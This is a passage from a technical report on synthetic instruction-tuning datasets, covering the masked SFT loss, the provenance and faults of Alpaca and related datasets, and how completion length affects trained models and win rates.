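# Completions in synthetic instruction-tuning datasets: how to examine them and what they teach a model

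## What instruction tuning trains a model to copy

Instruction tuning is a stage in the training of large language models. It starts from a base model, which its developers have trained only to predict the next token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) in a very large body of text. Instruction tuning trains that model further on requests paired with answers, so that it answers requests instead of just continuing the text. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows the difference with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, names George W. Bush and then goes on to the governor of Florida, gambling legislation and facts about the calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that base, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, and stops. Tülu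 3 also went through later training stages, but instruction tuning alone is enough to produce this change in manner. In an exercise from the same book, a base model with one billion parameters at first rambles and repeats the prompt, but after a few hundred steps of instruction tuning it gives short answers that end where they should.

Each training example has an instruction and a completion, which papers also call the prompt and the response. An invented example in the style of Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 examples that a Stanford group released in 2023, pairs the instruction "Explain why leaves change colour in autumn" with the completion "Sure! In autumn trees stop making chlorophyll, so the green fades and yellow pigments show through."

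In a synthetic dataset, a language model (the source model) writes the completions used to train another model (the student), whereas people write them in a human-written dataset. The source model for Alpaca was OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Some datasets combine human and model writing. The Vicuna data, for example, consist of conversations with ChatGPT that users shared, so people wrote the requests and ChatGPT wrote the answers. This report counts such data as synthetic because a model wrote the answers.

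Human-written sets of around 10,000 examples were among the best available soon after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. According to Lambert, large synthetic sets have since overtaken them on most tasks because strong models now write better completions than most people can supply at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. The sets have also grown, from roughly 10 million training tokens in Alpaca to about 500 million in the Tülu 3 data and something like 10 billion in OpenThoughts 3, a 2025 collection of worked reasoning. When a single model generates all the completions in a dataset, its habits recur throughout.

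### The loss

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual way to do instruction tuning. Software joins the instruction and the completion into one sequence of tokens, with markers to show where each begins. At every position the student assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens before that position. The loss is a number that measures how little probability the student gave to the tokens that actually came next, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring it down:

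$$
L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} m_t \log p_\theta(s_t \mid s_{<t}), \qquad
m_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s_t \text{ belongs to the completion} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

Here $s_t$ is the token at position $t$, $s_{<t}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ is the student's weights, $p_\theta$ is the probability the student assigns, and $m_t$ is the mask. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) uses this masked loss to train its models, and *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks* (Shi, 2025) gives the same sum over completion tokens alone. Some variants train on the instruction tokens too, but masking them is standard.

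In the autumn example, the student conditions on the words "Explain why leaves change colour in autumn", but its predictions of those words don't count towards the loss. The first token that counts is "Sure". If the student gives it a probability of 0.1, that position adds $-\ln 0.1 \approx 2.30$ to the loss; at 0.8 it adds only 0.22. Each later token, including those in "chlorophyll" and "pigments", adds to the loss in the same way. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) uses a typical set-up for training on Alpaca, in which the loss covers both the response and the end-of-text marker that closes it. The student therefore learns when to stop the same way it learns what to write, as a probability at each position, so it learns the length of the completions as well as their wording.

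The formula has no term for whether the completion is true or useful. If the source model had written that leaves turn yellow because the cold freezes them, training would have raised the probability of that sentence in the same way. The formula also doesn't allow for other good answers. As Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, the target at each position is a probability of 1 for the token in the data and 0 for every other token, even though a request usually has many valid answers. An answer that skipped the "Sure!" and opened with "In autumn" would be as good, but its first token has a target probability of 0.

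### From single completions to a distribution

One example pulls the student toward one answer. Many examples together pull it toward the proportions in which the answers occur. Write $q(y \mid x)$ for the share of completions to instruction $x$ that are $y$. This is the completion distribution for that instruction. The average loss over those completions then splits in two:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{y \sim q(\cdot \mid x)}\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta)
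$$

The first term, the entropy $H(q)$, measures how spread out the answers in the data are. It does not depend on the student, so training cannot change it. The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the student's distribution is from the data's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Lowering the loss therefore means moving the student toward $q$. Lambert derives this result for any training data, and *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) states it for the synthetic case, where $q$ is the source model's distribution of answers. Because the loss is averaged over answers drawn from the data, it is high when the student gives almost no probability to anything that occurs there regularly.

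A small calculation shows what this does to a verbal habit. Suppose a dataset holds 100 requests for short explanations like the one about leaves, and 80 of the completions open with "Sure". Let $p$ be the probability that the student gives to "Sure" as the first token after any such request. The part of the average loss that depends on $p$ is

$$
f(p) = -0.8 \ln p - 0.2 \ln (1-p)
$$

Setting its derivative, $-0.8/p + 0.2/(1-p)$, to zero gives $p = 0.8$. The loss there is about 0.50. At $p = 0.5$ it is 0.69, and at $p = 0.99$ it is 0.93, because a student that is nearly certain of "Sure" pays heavily for the 20 completions that begin some other way. (How those 20 divide among other openings adds to the loss but does not move the minimum.)

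The individual training updates give the same answer. Xie and colleagues give the gradient for each token's raw score, before it is converted to a probability, as the student's probability minus the target. Each example with "Sure" therefore raises the token's score in proportion to $1-p$, and each example without it lowers the score in proportion to $p$. These changes balance when $80(1-p) = 20p$, so again $p = 0.8$.

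The text users see then depends on decoding, the rule that turns probabilities into text. If the software samples from the student's probabilities unchanged, about 80 answers in 100 will open with "Sure". Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so all 100 will, and a habit found in only 51% of the completions would also appear every time. Sampling at a lower temperature sharpens the probabilities and gives a result in between. At a temperature of 0.5, if the only alternative opening has probability 0.2, the share of answers that open with "Sure" rises from 80% to 94%. Every later token depends on the ones before it, so greedy decoding always continues from "Sure". If the 20 other completions were the terse ones, their terseness disappears from the output too.

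The argument assumes that the student treats the 100 requests alike. Most instruction datasets have one completion per instruction, so a student that trained long enough could memorise each opening. In practice, the student uses the same weights for all the examples and trains on each one only a few times, so its openings end up closer to the pooled proportions, though they may not match them exactly.

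An experiment with known targets gives some idea of how well real models follow the theory. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for random numbers from stated mathematical distributions, and fine-tuned them with the masked loss on completions drawn from those distributions. On kinds of distribution left out of the training, the models' samples moved closer to the target in nearly every case, and the typical error fell by a factor of two to four. This took repetition, with 16 fresh draws for each prompt on each of two passes. The completions were single numbers and the models had already been through instruction tuning, so the result is stronger evidence that training pulls a model toward the distribution of its completions than of how large that pull is in ordinary data.

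A model can pick up a style quickly. In *Fine-tuning on simulated data outperforms prompting for agent tone of voice* (2025), more than 90% of a model's replies were conversational in tone after five passes over just 100 examples, given suitable training settings. Models can also pick up answer length. Alpaca, which the Stanford group trained on its dataset, typically gives shorter answers than ChatGPT, and Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, attribute this to the shorter outputs of text-davinci-003.

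### Properties of the completions

If the student moves toward the completion distribution, we can predict what it will do by describing that distribution. Six properties cover most of what matters.

| Property | What it describes | In the autumn example |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who or what wrote the completion | A person, text-davinci-003 or GPT-4 would each answer differently |
| Length | The number of tokens up to the end marker | One sentence after the greeting, where another source might write four paragraphs |
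| Style | Wording, tone and layout that could change while the content stayed the same | The opening "Sure!", plain prose, no bullet points |
| Accuracy | Whether the content is correct and answers the request | The loss of chlorophyll is the right explanation; freezing would be wrong |
| Diversity | How much completions differ from one another | Whether 100 answers share one opening and one line of explanation |
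| Fit to the student | How probable the student already finds the completion before training on it | Probably high for a plain sentence, lower for a page of plant chemistry |

Fit also depends on the base model, so the same completion can suit one model and not another. A reader can examine the other properties without training a model, although checking accuracy may require expert knowledge.

Length, style and diversity mean different things for a whole dataset and for a single instruction, and confusing the two leads to bad inferences. A dataset can look varied because its instructions vary, with one word for a synonym request and several hundred for an essay. The source model could still answer the request about autumn leaves in nearly the same words every time. Some models come close to this. Baldelli and colleagues gave their models 102 open-ended requests, such as "name a city", before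 any calibration training and sampled 100 answers to each. For Gemma-3-27B-it, an instruction-tuned model from Google, only about 6 in 100 answers were distinct on average. If such a model answered 50,000 different instructions, the dataset would still contain many different texts, but a student would learn that each request has more or less one answer.

The distribution of completions for one instruction is harder to see because most datasets include only one sample from it. Anyone with access to the source model can sample it again on the same instruction. Without that access, the next best option is to group similar requests, as in the calculation with "Sure", or to compare two datasets that share their instructions. GPT4-Alpaca uses the same 52,000 instructions as Alpaca, but its completions come from GPT-4. They are 2.5 times as long on average, according to figures from Wang and colleagues,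 and because the instructions match, the difference comes from the source models. Completions in the ShareGPT conversations, a reproduction of the Vicuna data, are about 5.5 times as long as Alpaca's, but the users' requests differ as well as the source model, and the two effects can't be separated from the averages alone.

### What goes into a score

Much of the research on fine-tuning proposes a method and supports it with a score, either the share of test questions answered correctly or a win rate (the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's answer to a rival's). Any such score depends on the base model, the data, the method (the loss, the choice of which weights to train, the learning rate and the number of passes) and the evaluation. A higher score is evidence for the method only if the other three are known and held equal.

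Wang and colleagues' experiments show how much each of those three can change a result when the training method, ordinary SFT, stays the same. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and the win rates come from GPT-4 judging their outputs against those of text-davinci-003.

After tuning on the same mixture of data, Pythia 6.9B reached a win rate of 23.5% and Llama 2 7B reached 57.3%. The models are nearly the same size, but Llama 2's pretraining used two trillion tokens and Pythia's used 300 billion. A tuning method tested on Llama 2 would therefore have looked much better than one tested on Pythia, even if the method itself was no better.

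The choice of evaluation can reverse how two models rank. A 7B model trained partly on completions from OpenAI's models had a win rate of 48.6%, ahead of a 65B model trained only on human-written data, at 43.4%. But the larger model scored 60% on grade-school math problems and the smaller one 25%, and human raters who judged each answer on its own found the larger model's answers acceptable more often. Lambert also warns that some prompt formats can lower a model's score from 60% to nearly zero.

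The training method can also matter. Xie and colleagues changed the loss while keeping the base model and dataset fixed, and reported better results than standard SFT in all ten of their combinations of dataset and model. But their loss also uses a second model's probabilities for alternative tokens. These provide information about good answers that the standard loss doesn't receive, so the method adds some data as well as changing the loss.

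The data made the largest difference. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the same LLaMA 13B base on Alpaca and on GPT4-Alpaca. The win rate rose from 21.9% with Alpaca to 63.1% with GPT4-Alpaca, while the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, rose by less than two points. Both runs used the same instructions, training method and judge. If one run had been presented as a new method, a reader who didn't check who wrote the completions would have credited the method with the 41-point gain.

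## Finding out who wrote the completions

A change of source model explained the 41-point gap between Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca. Nobody could have traced the gap to its cause if both files had been named "Alpaca", and several files in circulation do have that name. Papers have credited Alpaca's answers to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT. To know what a student model copied, we need to know how its dataset was made, and many datasets started from the same 175 tasks.

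### From 175 human-written tasks to Alpaca

The tasks come from Self-Instruct, a method Yizhong Wang and colleagues published in 2022. People wrote 175 tasks, each with an example answer. Software put a few of them into a prompt for davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, which continued the list with new instructions. Davinci then wrote inputs and answers for each instruction, using one procedure for classification tasks and another for the rest. These answers were the first set of completions. The software discarded instructions that closely resembled earlier ones and added the others to the pool of examples for later prompts.

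The Stanford group started from the same 175 tasks and simplified the procedure, as described in its README (reproduced on Ecosyste.ms). It replaced davinci with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. It also stopped treating classification tasks separately, generated one answer per instruction instead of Self-Instruct's two or three, and had the model write a long list of tasks in each call. The whole dataset cost less than $500 to generate.

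The generation script, which the group published under its GitHub name tatsu-lab, makes each call like this:

1. It picks three of the 175 tasks at random and prints them as items 1 to 3 of a list, each with an instruction, an optional input and an output.
2. Text-davinci-003 continues the list from item 4. It writes instructions, inputs and answers in one pass, and the software stops it when it reaches number 20.
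3. The software cuts the reply into items. It drops an item if the instruction has fewer than four words or more than 150, begins with "Write a program", or contains a word such as "image", "graph" or "video" that suggests a task for something other than a text model.
4. It compares each remaining instruction with all the earlier ones and drops it if the wording overlaps too much (above 0.7 on ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 1 for how much wording two texts share in the same order).

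The group describes this as generating 20 instructions at once, but a call yields at most 16 new ones, because the three human-written tasks take up the first places and the model never writes the twentieth. The script also caps each reply at 3,072 tokens, so a full list leaves about 190 tokens for each instruction, input and answer together. This may be one reason the answers are short, apart from the tendencies of text-davinci-003. The filters in steps 3 and 4 check the instructions but not the answers.

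The finished file has 52,002 examples. About 40% of them have an input, such as a passage to summarise.

### Other datasets, other writers

GPT4-Alpaca comes from *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (Peng and colleagues, 2023). Its answer file also appears in Alpaca-LoRA, a project that reproduced Alpaca with LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training small additions to the weights. In Hack Liberty's mirror of that project, the file has 260,012 lines, which is 52,002 answers at five lines per example, plus an opening and a closing bracket. GPT-4 answered existing instructions, whereas text-davinci-003 wrote its own instructions and answered them in the same pass. Some of the difference between the two sets may therefore come from how the researchers prompted the models, not only from which model answered.

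Evol-Instruct, the 2023 dataset behind the WizardLM models, also changes the instructions. ChatGPT rewrites each of Alpaca's instructions into a harder or rarer one, for example by adding a constraint, and then answers the new instruction. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) reports that four rounds produced 250,000 instructions, and that the final dataset is a subset of 70,000. It also gives a total of 624,000 instruction-response pairs (52,000 × 4 × 3), which doesn't fit 250,000 instructions with one answer each. The larger figure looks more like a count of calls to ChatGPT, with three for each instruction in each round.

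For Vicuna, university researchers gathered about 70,000 conversations from the website ShareGPT. The conversations often run to several turns, so later answers depend on earlier ones. They also include users' follow-ups and corrections, which Alpaca's single exchanges don't have.

People wrote the answers in three other sets from 2023. Employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly. Volunteers wrote the conversations in Open Assistant, where each message can have several alternative replies. For LIMA, researchers mostly selected questions and answers from sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and wrote others themselves. They looked for questions on varied subjects and answers in a consistent style.

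The table also includes three larger mixtures from 2024 and 2025.

| Dataset | Source of the instructions | Writer of the completions | Size | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 human-written tasks, extended by davinci | davinci | About 82,000 examples | Single |
| Alpaca | The same 175 tasks, extended by text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-003 | 52,002 examples | Single |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Alpaca | GPT-4 | 52,002 examples | Single |
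| Evol-Instruct | Alpaca, rewritten by ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 70,000 examples | Single |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | About 70,000 conversations | Often several |
| Dolly | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | About 15,000 examples | Single |
| Open Assistant | Volunteers | Volunteers | About 161,000 messages | Often several |
| LIMA | Web users and researchers | Web users and researchers | 1,000 examples | Nearly all single |
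| Tulu-3-SFT-Mix | Chatbot users, older datasets, GPT-4o | Several models, some people | 939,344 examples | 95% single |
| SmolTalk | Mostly models, plus older datasets | Several models | About 1.1 million examples | 70% several |
| TuluTalk | Selected from the previous two | As in the previous two | 808,000 examples | Mixed |

Four of these sets derive from the same 175 tasks. Testing a method on Alpaca, GPT4-Alpaca and Evol-Instruct therefore covers only one family of instructions, and any gap in what the original tasks cover may recur in all three.

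### Faults in Alpaca's answers

In its datasheet, *Alpaca Instruction Following Dataset*, tatsu-lab answered "no" to the standard question about whether any information is missing from individual examples, but some examples have no completion.

In *DONKII*, Weber-Genzel, Litschko and colleagues (2023) examined 300 Alpaca examples that no longer appeared in AlpacaDataCleaned, a version that volunteers had corrected. They paired each one with a similar example from the corrected set. Three annotators, who weren't told which was which, judged whether one of the two was clearly worse because it contained an error. The annotators agreed on 146 faulty examples. Of these, 77 contained noise, such as the words "No input required" where the input should be. Another 29 called for a web browser, an image or a table, and 14 had errors of fact or arithmetic. The researchers started from examples that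 volunteers had already changed or removed, so these counts can't give an error rate for all of Alpaca.

One of the empty answers follows the instruction "Create a flow chart to explain the working of a web browser." The generation script should have dropped this instruction, since "flowchart" is on the list of forbidden words, but the filter matches only that spelling and the model wrote it as two words. No later step in the script checks for blank answers.

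Other answers describe material that the model did not have. In one example, the instruction asks for a summary of a New York Times article and the input is a link. Text-davinci-003 had no web access, but it supplied a title for the article and described its contents. Another example has only the words "Dataset of 500 people with the variable 'income'" as its input, and the answer gives the mean income as $50,000. A student model trained on such examples is given confident answers where the right response would be to ask for the missing material.

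The arithmetic can go wrong at the last step. Asked for the mean of 3, 4, 6, 10 and 11, text-davinci-003 correctly added the numbers to get 34, divided by 5, and gave 6.4 instead of 6.8. Someone skimming the data could easily miss the error because the method is right and the working looks careful.

Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, also list merged instructions among the problems the volunteers set out to fix. An invented example is the instruction "Name a fruit" with an answer that reads "Apple" and then runs on into "6. Instruction: Name a planet" and its answer. The script could produce this because it separates items only where text-davinci-003 has written "###". If the model omits the "###" between items 5 and 6, the script treats all of item 6 as part of the answer to item 5. The later items then no longer have the numbers the script expects, so it discards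 them.

The stop rule could cause another fault. The software stops the model at the characters "20.", which are meant to mark item 20 but can also end a sentence, as in "The games moved from 2020." The reply would break off there, and the script would keep the unfinished item, because it discards an unfinished last item only when the reply has hit its length limit.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues tried to find the faulty examples automatically by training small models on the data and ranking the examples by how little probability the models gave to the answer. They expected errors to be hard to predict. On Alpaca, the best result was an average precision of 55%, compared with 45% for a random ranking. For noise, the most common fault, ranking by average probability did hardly better than chance. Errors that look like ordinary text, such as the mean of 6.4, may be about as predictable as correct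 answers. Reading a sample is therefore still necessary. It is also easy, since the Alpaca team released the whole dataset as one 21.7 MB file, and Willison, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, describes exploring it with Datasette Lite.

A student model is more likely to learn errors that follow a pattern than scattered ones. Weber-Genzel and colleagues prompted T0, a model from another project, with a question format that T0's training data had always paired with an empty answer. T0 always gave an empty answer. But when they trained a model on data with errors in about 8% of the examples, its overall score fell by only 0.2 points.

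### One name for several files

People have tried to fix Alpaca's faults by filtering its examples or rewriting them. Filtering removes some examples but doesn't change who wrote the rest. *AlpaGasus* (2023) uses a language model to score the examples and keeps the highest-scoring ones. In one of its experiments, a model trained on 2,000 of these outperformed a model trained on all 52,000 on three of four test sets. When a dataset is rewritten, as in Recycled-Alpaca, a language model improves the examples, so the dataset no longer shows what text-davinci-003 wrote.

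Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe AlpacaDataCleaned as a partly corrected Alpaca, in which volunteers fixed errors by hand and with rules. A few months later, Huerta-Enochian and Ko wrote that the project had combined it with the GPT-4 answers. They report that the average answer had grown from 65 tokens to 163, while the instructions and inputs had hardly changed, and their totals imply that the file had only about 240 fewer examples than the original. Removing so few examples can't make the average answer 2.5 times as long. Wang and colleagues found the same ratio between the lengths of GPT-4's answers and the original ones, so the most likely explanation is that GPT-4 wrote nearly all the answers in this version.

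The data that Weber-Genzel and colleagues used don't show this change. The answers in the data average 44 words, which is about right for text-davinci-003 and far too short for GPT-4. So the name "AlpacaDataCleaned" covers at least two datasets with answers from different models, and only the date or the file shows which one a study used.

The switch could also affect people who never chose a dataset. The Alpaca-LoRA note announcing the GPT-4 answers is dated 4/6. Another change to the project, also mirrored by Hack Liberty, replaces a local file of cleaned Alpaca data in the example training command with a hosted copy called yahma/alpaca-cleaned. A model described as trained with "the Alpaca-LoRA recipe" may therefore have been trained on either file, depending on when the code was downloaded.

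*CASTILLO* (2025), a study of the length of models' responses, uses the hosted copy and credits the answers in it to GPT-3. That copy probably includes the merge, in which case GPT-4 wrote most of them. The mistake does little harm there because the study uses the dataset for its prompts, but it would matter a great deal in a study of fine-tuning.

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (Ghosh et al., 2024) describes Alpaca as made by prompting ChatGPT. Taori and colleagues, who made Alpaca, used text-davinci-003 and list it separately from ChatGPT. "GPT-3.5" is accurate but ambiguous, since people use that label for both models. A reader who thinks ChatGPT wrote the data will expect longer answers than Alpaca has, and may look for ChatGPT's characteristic refusals.

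A dataset derived from another may use a different part of the original examples as the completion. Huerta-Enochian and Ko built AlpacaDataShort by reversing long examples, so that the student reads the original answer and has to predict the instruction. Someone who knew only that the data came from a cleaned version of Alpaca would misjudge both what the student learned to write from these examples and who wrote it.

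Vicuna's developers never released the conversations they used, so researchers can't check other datasets against the original. Studies that refer to Vicuna or ShareGPT data use collections that other people assembled. These collections can differ in their dates and filters, and some leave out conversations in which ChatGPT refused a request. "ChatGPT" is also a vague label, because OpenAI kept updating the model and, from March 2023, paying users could choose GPT-4. Later collections may therefore mix answers from quite different models.

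### Tülu 3, SmolTalk and TuluTalk

The completions in recent datasets usually come from more than one writer. *Fixing It in Post* (Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues, 2025) compared two of the largest open mixtures. One is Tulu-3-SFT-Mix, the training data for Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built from older datasets, adding new prompts to fill the gaps. The older material includes Open Assistant, which has human-written answers, and WildChat, a collection of logged conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4o wrote many of the new prompts, based on descriptions of imaginary people. Mathematics makes up 36% of the examples and coding 15%, so the mixture leans toward problems with definite answers.

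Hugging Face built SmolTalk to make small models good at conversation. One large part uses Magpie, a method in which an instruction-tuned model receives only the marker that opens the user's turn, then writes a plausible request and answers it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct produced three further parts on rewriting, summarising and following constraints. The rest includes existing collections for mathematics, code and long documents. Editing, creative writing, brainstorming and advice make up about 30% of SmolTalk and about 10% of the Tülu data.

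Djuhera and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label every example in both sets. The labels cover the type of task, its difficulty, the quality of the user's request (from very poor to excellent) and a score for the response. A second model marked whether the content was safe. The original Magpie labelling tools read only the first exchange of a conversation, so the researchers changed them to read every turn, which matters for SmolTalk. Fewer than 3% of the examples failed to get a label.

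One model rated more than 80% of the requests in both sets as good or excellent, and around 10% as poor or very poor, usually because they were unclear or lacked context. In single-turn examples, worse requests tended to have worse answers. In longer conversations, the answers often scored well anyway because a later turn had cleared up the confusion. The difficulty label had almost no relation to quality. All of these judgments come from that one model and, like other model judges, it may give a fluent wrong answer a high score.

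The researchers used the labels to build a smaller mixture, first testing their selection rules on about a tenth of each dataset. They kept only examples with excellent requests and high-scoring answers, which left 80,000 examples but changed the balance of tasks. Information-seeking requests fell to 12%, from 25% in the Tülu sample and 20% in SmolTalk. A Llama 3.1 8B model trained on the selection scored worse on coding than models trained on either unfiltered sample. The researchers then relaxed the thresholds to bring back 3,000 examples from the tasks that had shrunk. Coding scores recovered somewhat, as did the Llama model's mathematics score. Both models they trained still had their best average score with the unfiltered SmolTalk sample.

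On the full datasets the relaxed rules kept 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than the Tülu mixture and 27% fewer than SmolTalk. This is TuluTalk. With the training settings held fixed, the average scores over 14 benchmarks were:

- for Llama 3.1 8B, 51.62 with TuluTalk, 51.38 with SmolTalk and 50.32 with Tülu;
- for SmolLM2 1.7B, 35.89 with TuluTalk, 35.49 with SmolTalk and 35.16 with Tülu.

TuluTalk's lead over SmolTalk on the Llama model is 0.24 points. The SmolTalk model would have come out ahead if it had solved six more of the 164 problems in HumanEval, one of the coding benchmarks. TuluTalk also scores lower than the Tülu data on HumanEval, at 56.5% against 58.5%. The results support the claim that a model can do about as well with roughly a fifth less data. They are weaker evidence that filtering for quality improves the model, because TuluTalk differs from each of the other datasets in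 two ways: it leaves out low-rated examples, and it combines both sources. A random mixture of the same size from both sources would separate the two effects, but the main comparison doesn't include one.

The results table also has a misprint. It gives each model the same score on GPQA (graduate-level science questions) as on MuSR (multi-step reasoning), though the two benchmarks are unrelated. The averages appear to be correct, and working backward from them gives TuluTalk's Llama model about 29 on GPQA, not the 40.62 printed in the table.

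### A provenance checklist

Six details are worth recording before training on a synthetic dataset, or asking for when a paper reports a result on one. Most take only a few minutes to find when the dataset's code is public.

- **The exact version.** Note the file, its download date and its number of examples. For anything in the Alpaca family, match the rows to the original file by instruction and count the identical answers, then do the same with the GPT-4 file. This settles directly what average lengths can only suggest. Check the licence for that version too: Alpaca's datasheet gives one that requires only attribution, and its README gives one that forbids commercial use.

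- **The source model and date.** "GPT-3.5" or "ChatGPT" is too vague. The date matters because a company can change the model behind a name or withdraw it. OpenAI shut down text-davinci-003 in January 2024, so nobody can now draw a second answer to Alpaca's instructions from the same model. In a mixture, each part needs its own entry.

- **The sampling settings.** Alpaca's script sampled at a temperature of 1 with no cut-off for unlikely tokens. Greedy decoding would have produced more uniform answers. Note also how many answers there are per instruction, and whether the model wrote them singly or in a batch.

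- **The filters.** Find out whether they examined the instruction, the answer or both. If a model did the scoring, record which one, since its preferences now shape the data. Compare the mix of tasks before and after, as Djuhera and colleagues did when their coding scores fell.

- **Truncation.** This can happen when the source model writes and again when the student trains. The original Alpaca training cut examples at 512 tokens. So does the default setting of PyTorch's *alpaca_cleaned_dataset*, a ready-made loader for the hosted cleaned copy. Few of text-davinci-003's answers reach that limit, but GPT-4's are longer and more will. An answer that loses its ending also loses the marker that teaches the student to stop.

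- **The chat template.** This is the fixed text around each instruction and answer. Alpaca's opens with "Below is an instruction that describes a task" and has one version for examples with an input and another for those without. *CASTILLO* uses the same data with no such opening. Whoever evaluates the student should use the template from its training. Check the loss mask at the same time, because PyTorch's loader by default trains the student on the instructions as well as the answers.

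## Measuring completion length and predicting its effect

Anyone with the exact dataset file can measure the length of its completions in a few minutes. Among the datasets Wang and colleagues compared, completions average 29.3 tokens in Self-Instruct, 64.6 in Alpaca, 161.8 in GPT4-Alpaca and 357.8 in ShareGPT. Differences this large affect how long the student model's answers are and which part of a training mixture influences the student most. They also affect its win rate, because models used as judges tend to favor long answers.

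### What to compute

An average can mislead because a few very long texts pull it up. For example, the prompts that *CASTILLO* took from ShareGPT average 260.5 tokens, but half of them have 64 or fewer. Completion lengths can be just as lopsided, so it helps to report the median and some upper percentiles, such as the 90th and 99th, alongside the average. Percentiles also reveal truncation, because texts cut at a limit pile up at one length. The 99th percentile and the maximum for the ShareGPT prompts are both 2,534 tokens, because the study capped prompts at 2,500 and the chat template probably added the other 34.

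Tokens should be counted with the student's own tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Different tokenizers can split the same text into different numbers of tokens, and the context limit (the longest sequence allowed in training) applies to the student's tokens. That limit covers the template, instruction and completion together, so the figure to report is the share of whole examples that exceed it.

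A completion length reported for conversations also needs a unit, either one answer or all the answers in an example. Wang and colleagues list an average of 3.2 turns and 357.8 completion tokens for ShareGPT examples, but don't say which unit they used. The figure is probably per answer, because that gives about 1,145 completion tokens per example, or 1,372 with the user's messages, which makes sense for long conversations that the researchers had split into blocks of up to 2,048 tokens. In that case, truncation affected their 30B and 65B models, which were trained with a limit of 1,024 tokens. If blocks of at most 2,048 tokens average 1,372, at least a third of them must be longer than 1,024.

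A cap on the source model's answer length shortens the completions and can also change which questions stay in the dataset. *Hide to See* (2026), a study of distilling models that reason about images, capped answers at 4,096 tokens by default and also tried 8,192. It reports length percentiles for both settings, and it kept the number of correct examples at 19,000 so that only the length changed. A filter for correctness removes most answers that are cut off, because they rarely reach a correct result, and this probably removes the hardest questions.

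The length of one completion is weak evidence of how long the source model's answers to that instruction usually are. *CASTILLO* drew ten answers to each prompt from each of 13 models, with the settings fixed. The standard deviation of the ten lengths was between 7% and 45% of their average, depending on the model and the dataset. Some answers became repetitive and ran to the cap of 15,000 tokens. It's better to count these faulty answers separately than to let them raise the average.

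### How a mixture divides the loss

In a dataset that combines Alpaca and ShareGPT, Alpaca supplies 52,002 of the 220,866 examples, or 23.5%, but only about 1.7% of the completion tokens. Its completions contain 52,002 × 64.6 ≈ 3.4 million tokens, while ShareGPT's contain 168,864 × 3.2 × 357.8 ≈ 193 million.

Which percentage matters depends on how the training software averages the loss. If it averages over all completion tokens, each token counts equally and Alpaca has 1.7% of the weight. If it first averages within each example and then over the examples, each example counts equally and Alpaca has 23.5%.

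The difference is greatest for the first token of an answer, which sets the manner of what follows, and for the end marker, which sets the length. Each answer has one of each, and ShareGPT has about 540,000 answers, so Alpaca has 8.8% of these tokens. Averaging within examples gives each of them much more weight in a short example, where it is one of about 65 tokens, than in a long one, where it is one of about 1,145.

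| Alpaca's share of the weight | Averaging over all tokens | Averaging within each example first |
|---|---|---|
| All completion tokens | 1.7% | 23.5% |
| Opening tokens and end markers | 8.8% | 63% |

These figures treat every example in a dataset as having the average length. (If 357.8 tokens were the total for a whole conversation, the 1.7% would become 5.3% and the 63% would become 35%.)

If every ShareGPT answer opened with "Sure", every Alpaca answer opened with "The", and the student couldn't tell the two kinds of request apart, it would give "Sure" a probability of about 91% when the software averaged over tokens and 37% when it averaged within examples, by the calculation in the first section. Greedy decoding would then always produce "Sure" after training with the first method and "The" after training with the second.

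Papers often don't say which average they used, and the average can depend on the hardware. Much training software averages over the tokens in each small batch and then averages across batches. This amounts to averaging within examples if each batch has one example, and comes close to averaging over all tokens if each batch has many.

Even when the averaging method is known, token share predicts a dataset's effect imperfectly. Wang and colleagues' mixture of human and GPT data contains ShareGPT and six other datasets. By the same arithmetic, ShareGPT has 34% of the examples and 86% of the completion tokens. If token share alone determined the effect, a model trained on the mixture should have had a win rate close to that of a model trained on ShareGPT alone. At 13B, the mixture model's win rate was 56.5% and the ShareGPT model's was 70.5%. One reason may be that the other six datasets, whose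 answers are mostly short, supply 39% of the end markers.

### Longer completions and higher win rates

Wang and colleagues trained the same LLaMA 13B model on each of twelve datasets. The table shows eight of them, ordered by completion length. Flan V2 consists of older language tasks that people rewrote as instructions, and CoT consists of questions with human-written reasoning. The win rates again show how often GPT-4 judged a model's completion better than text-davinci-003's, here on the 805 instructions in the AlpacaEval test.

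| Training data | Average completion (tokens) | Win rate | MMLU (factual knowledge) | Grade-school math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 29.3 | 5.0% | 30.4% | 11.0% |
| Flan V2 | 31.2 | 3.2% | 50.6% | 20.0% |
| CoT | 53.2 | 6.0% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| Alpaca | 64.6 | 21.9% | 45.0% | 9.5% |
| Dolly | 91.3 | 13.7% | 45.6% | 18.0% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 161.8 | 63.1% | 46.9% | 16.5% |
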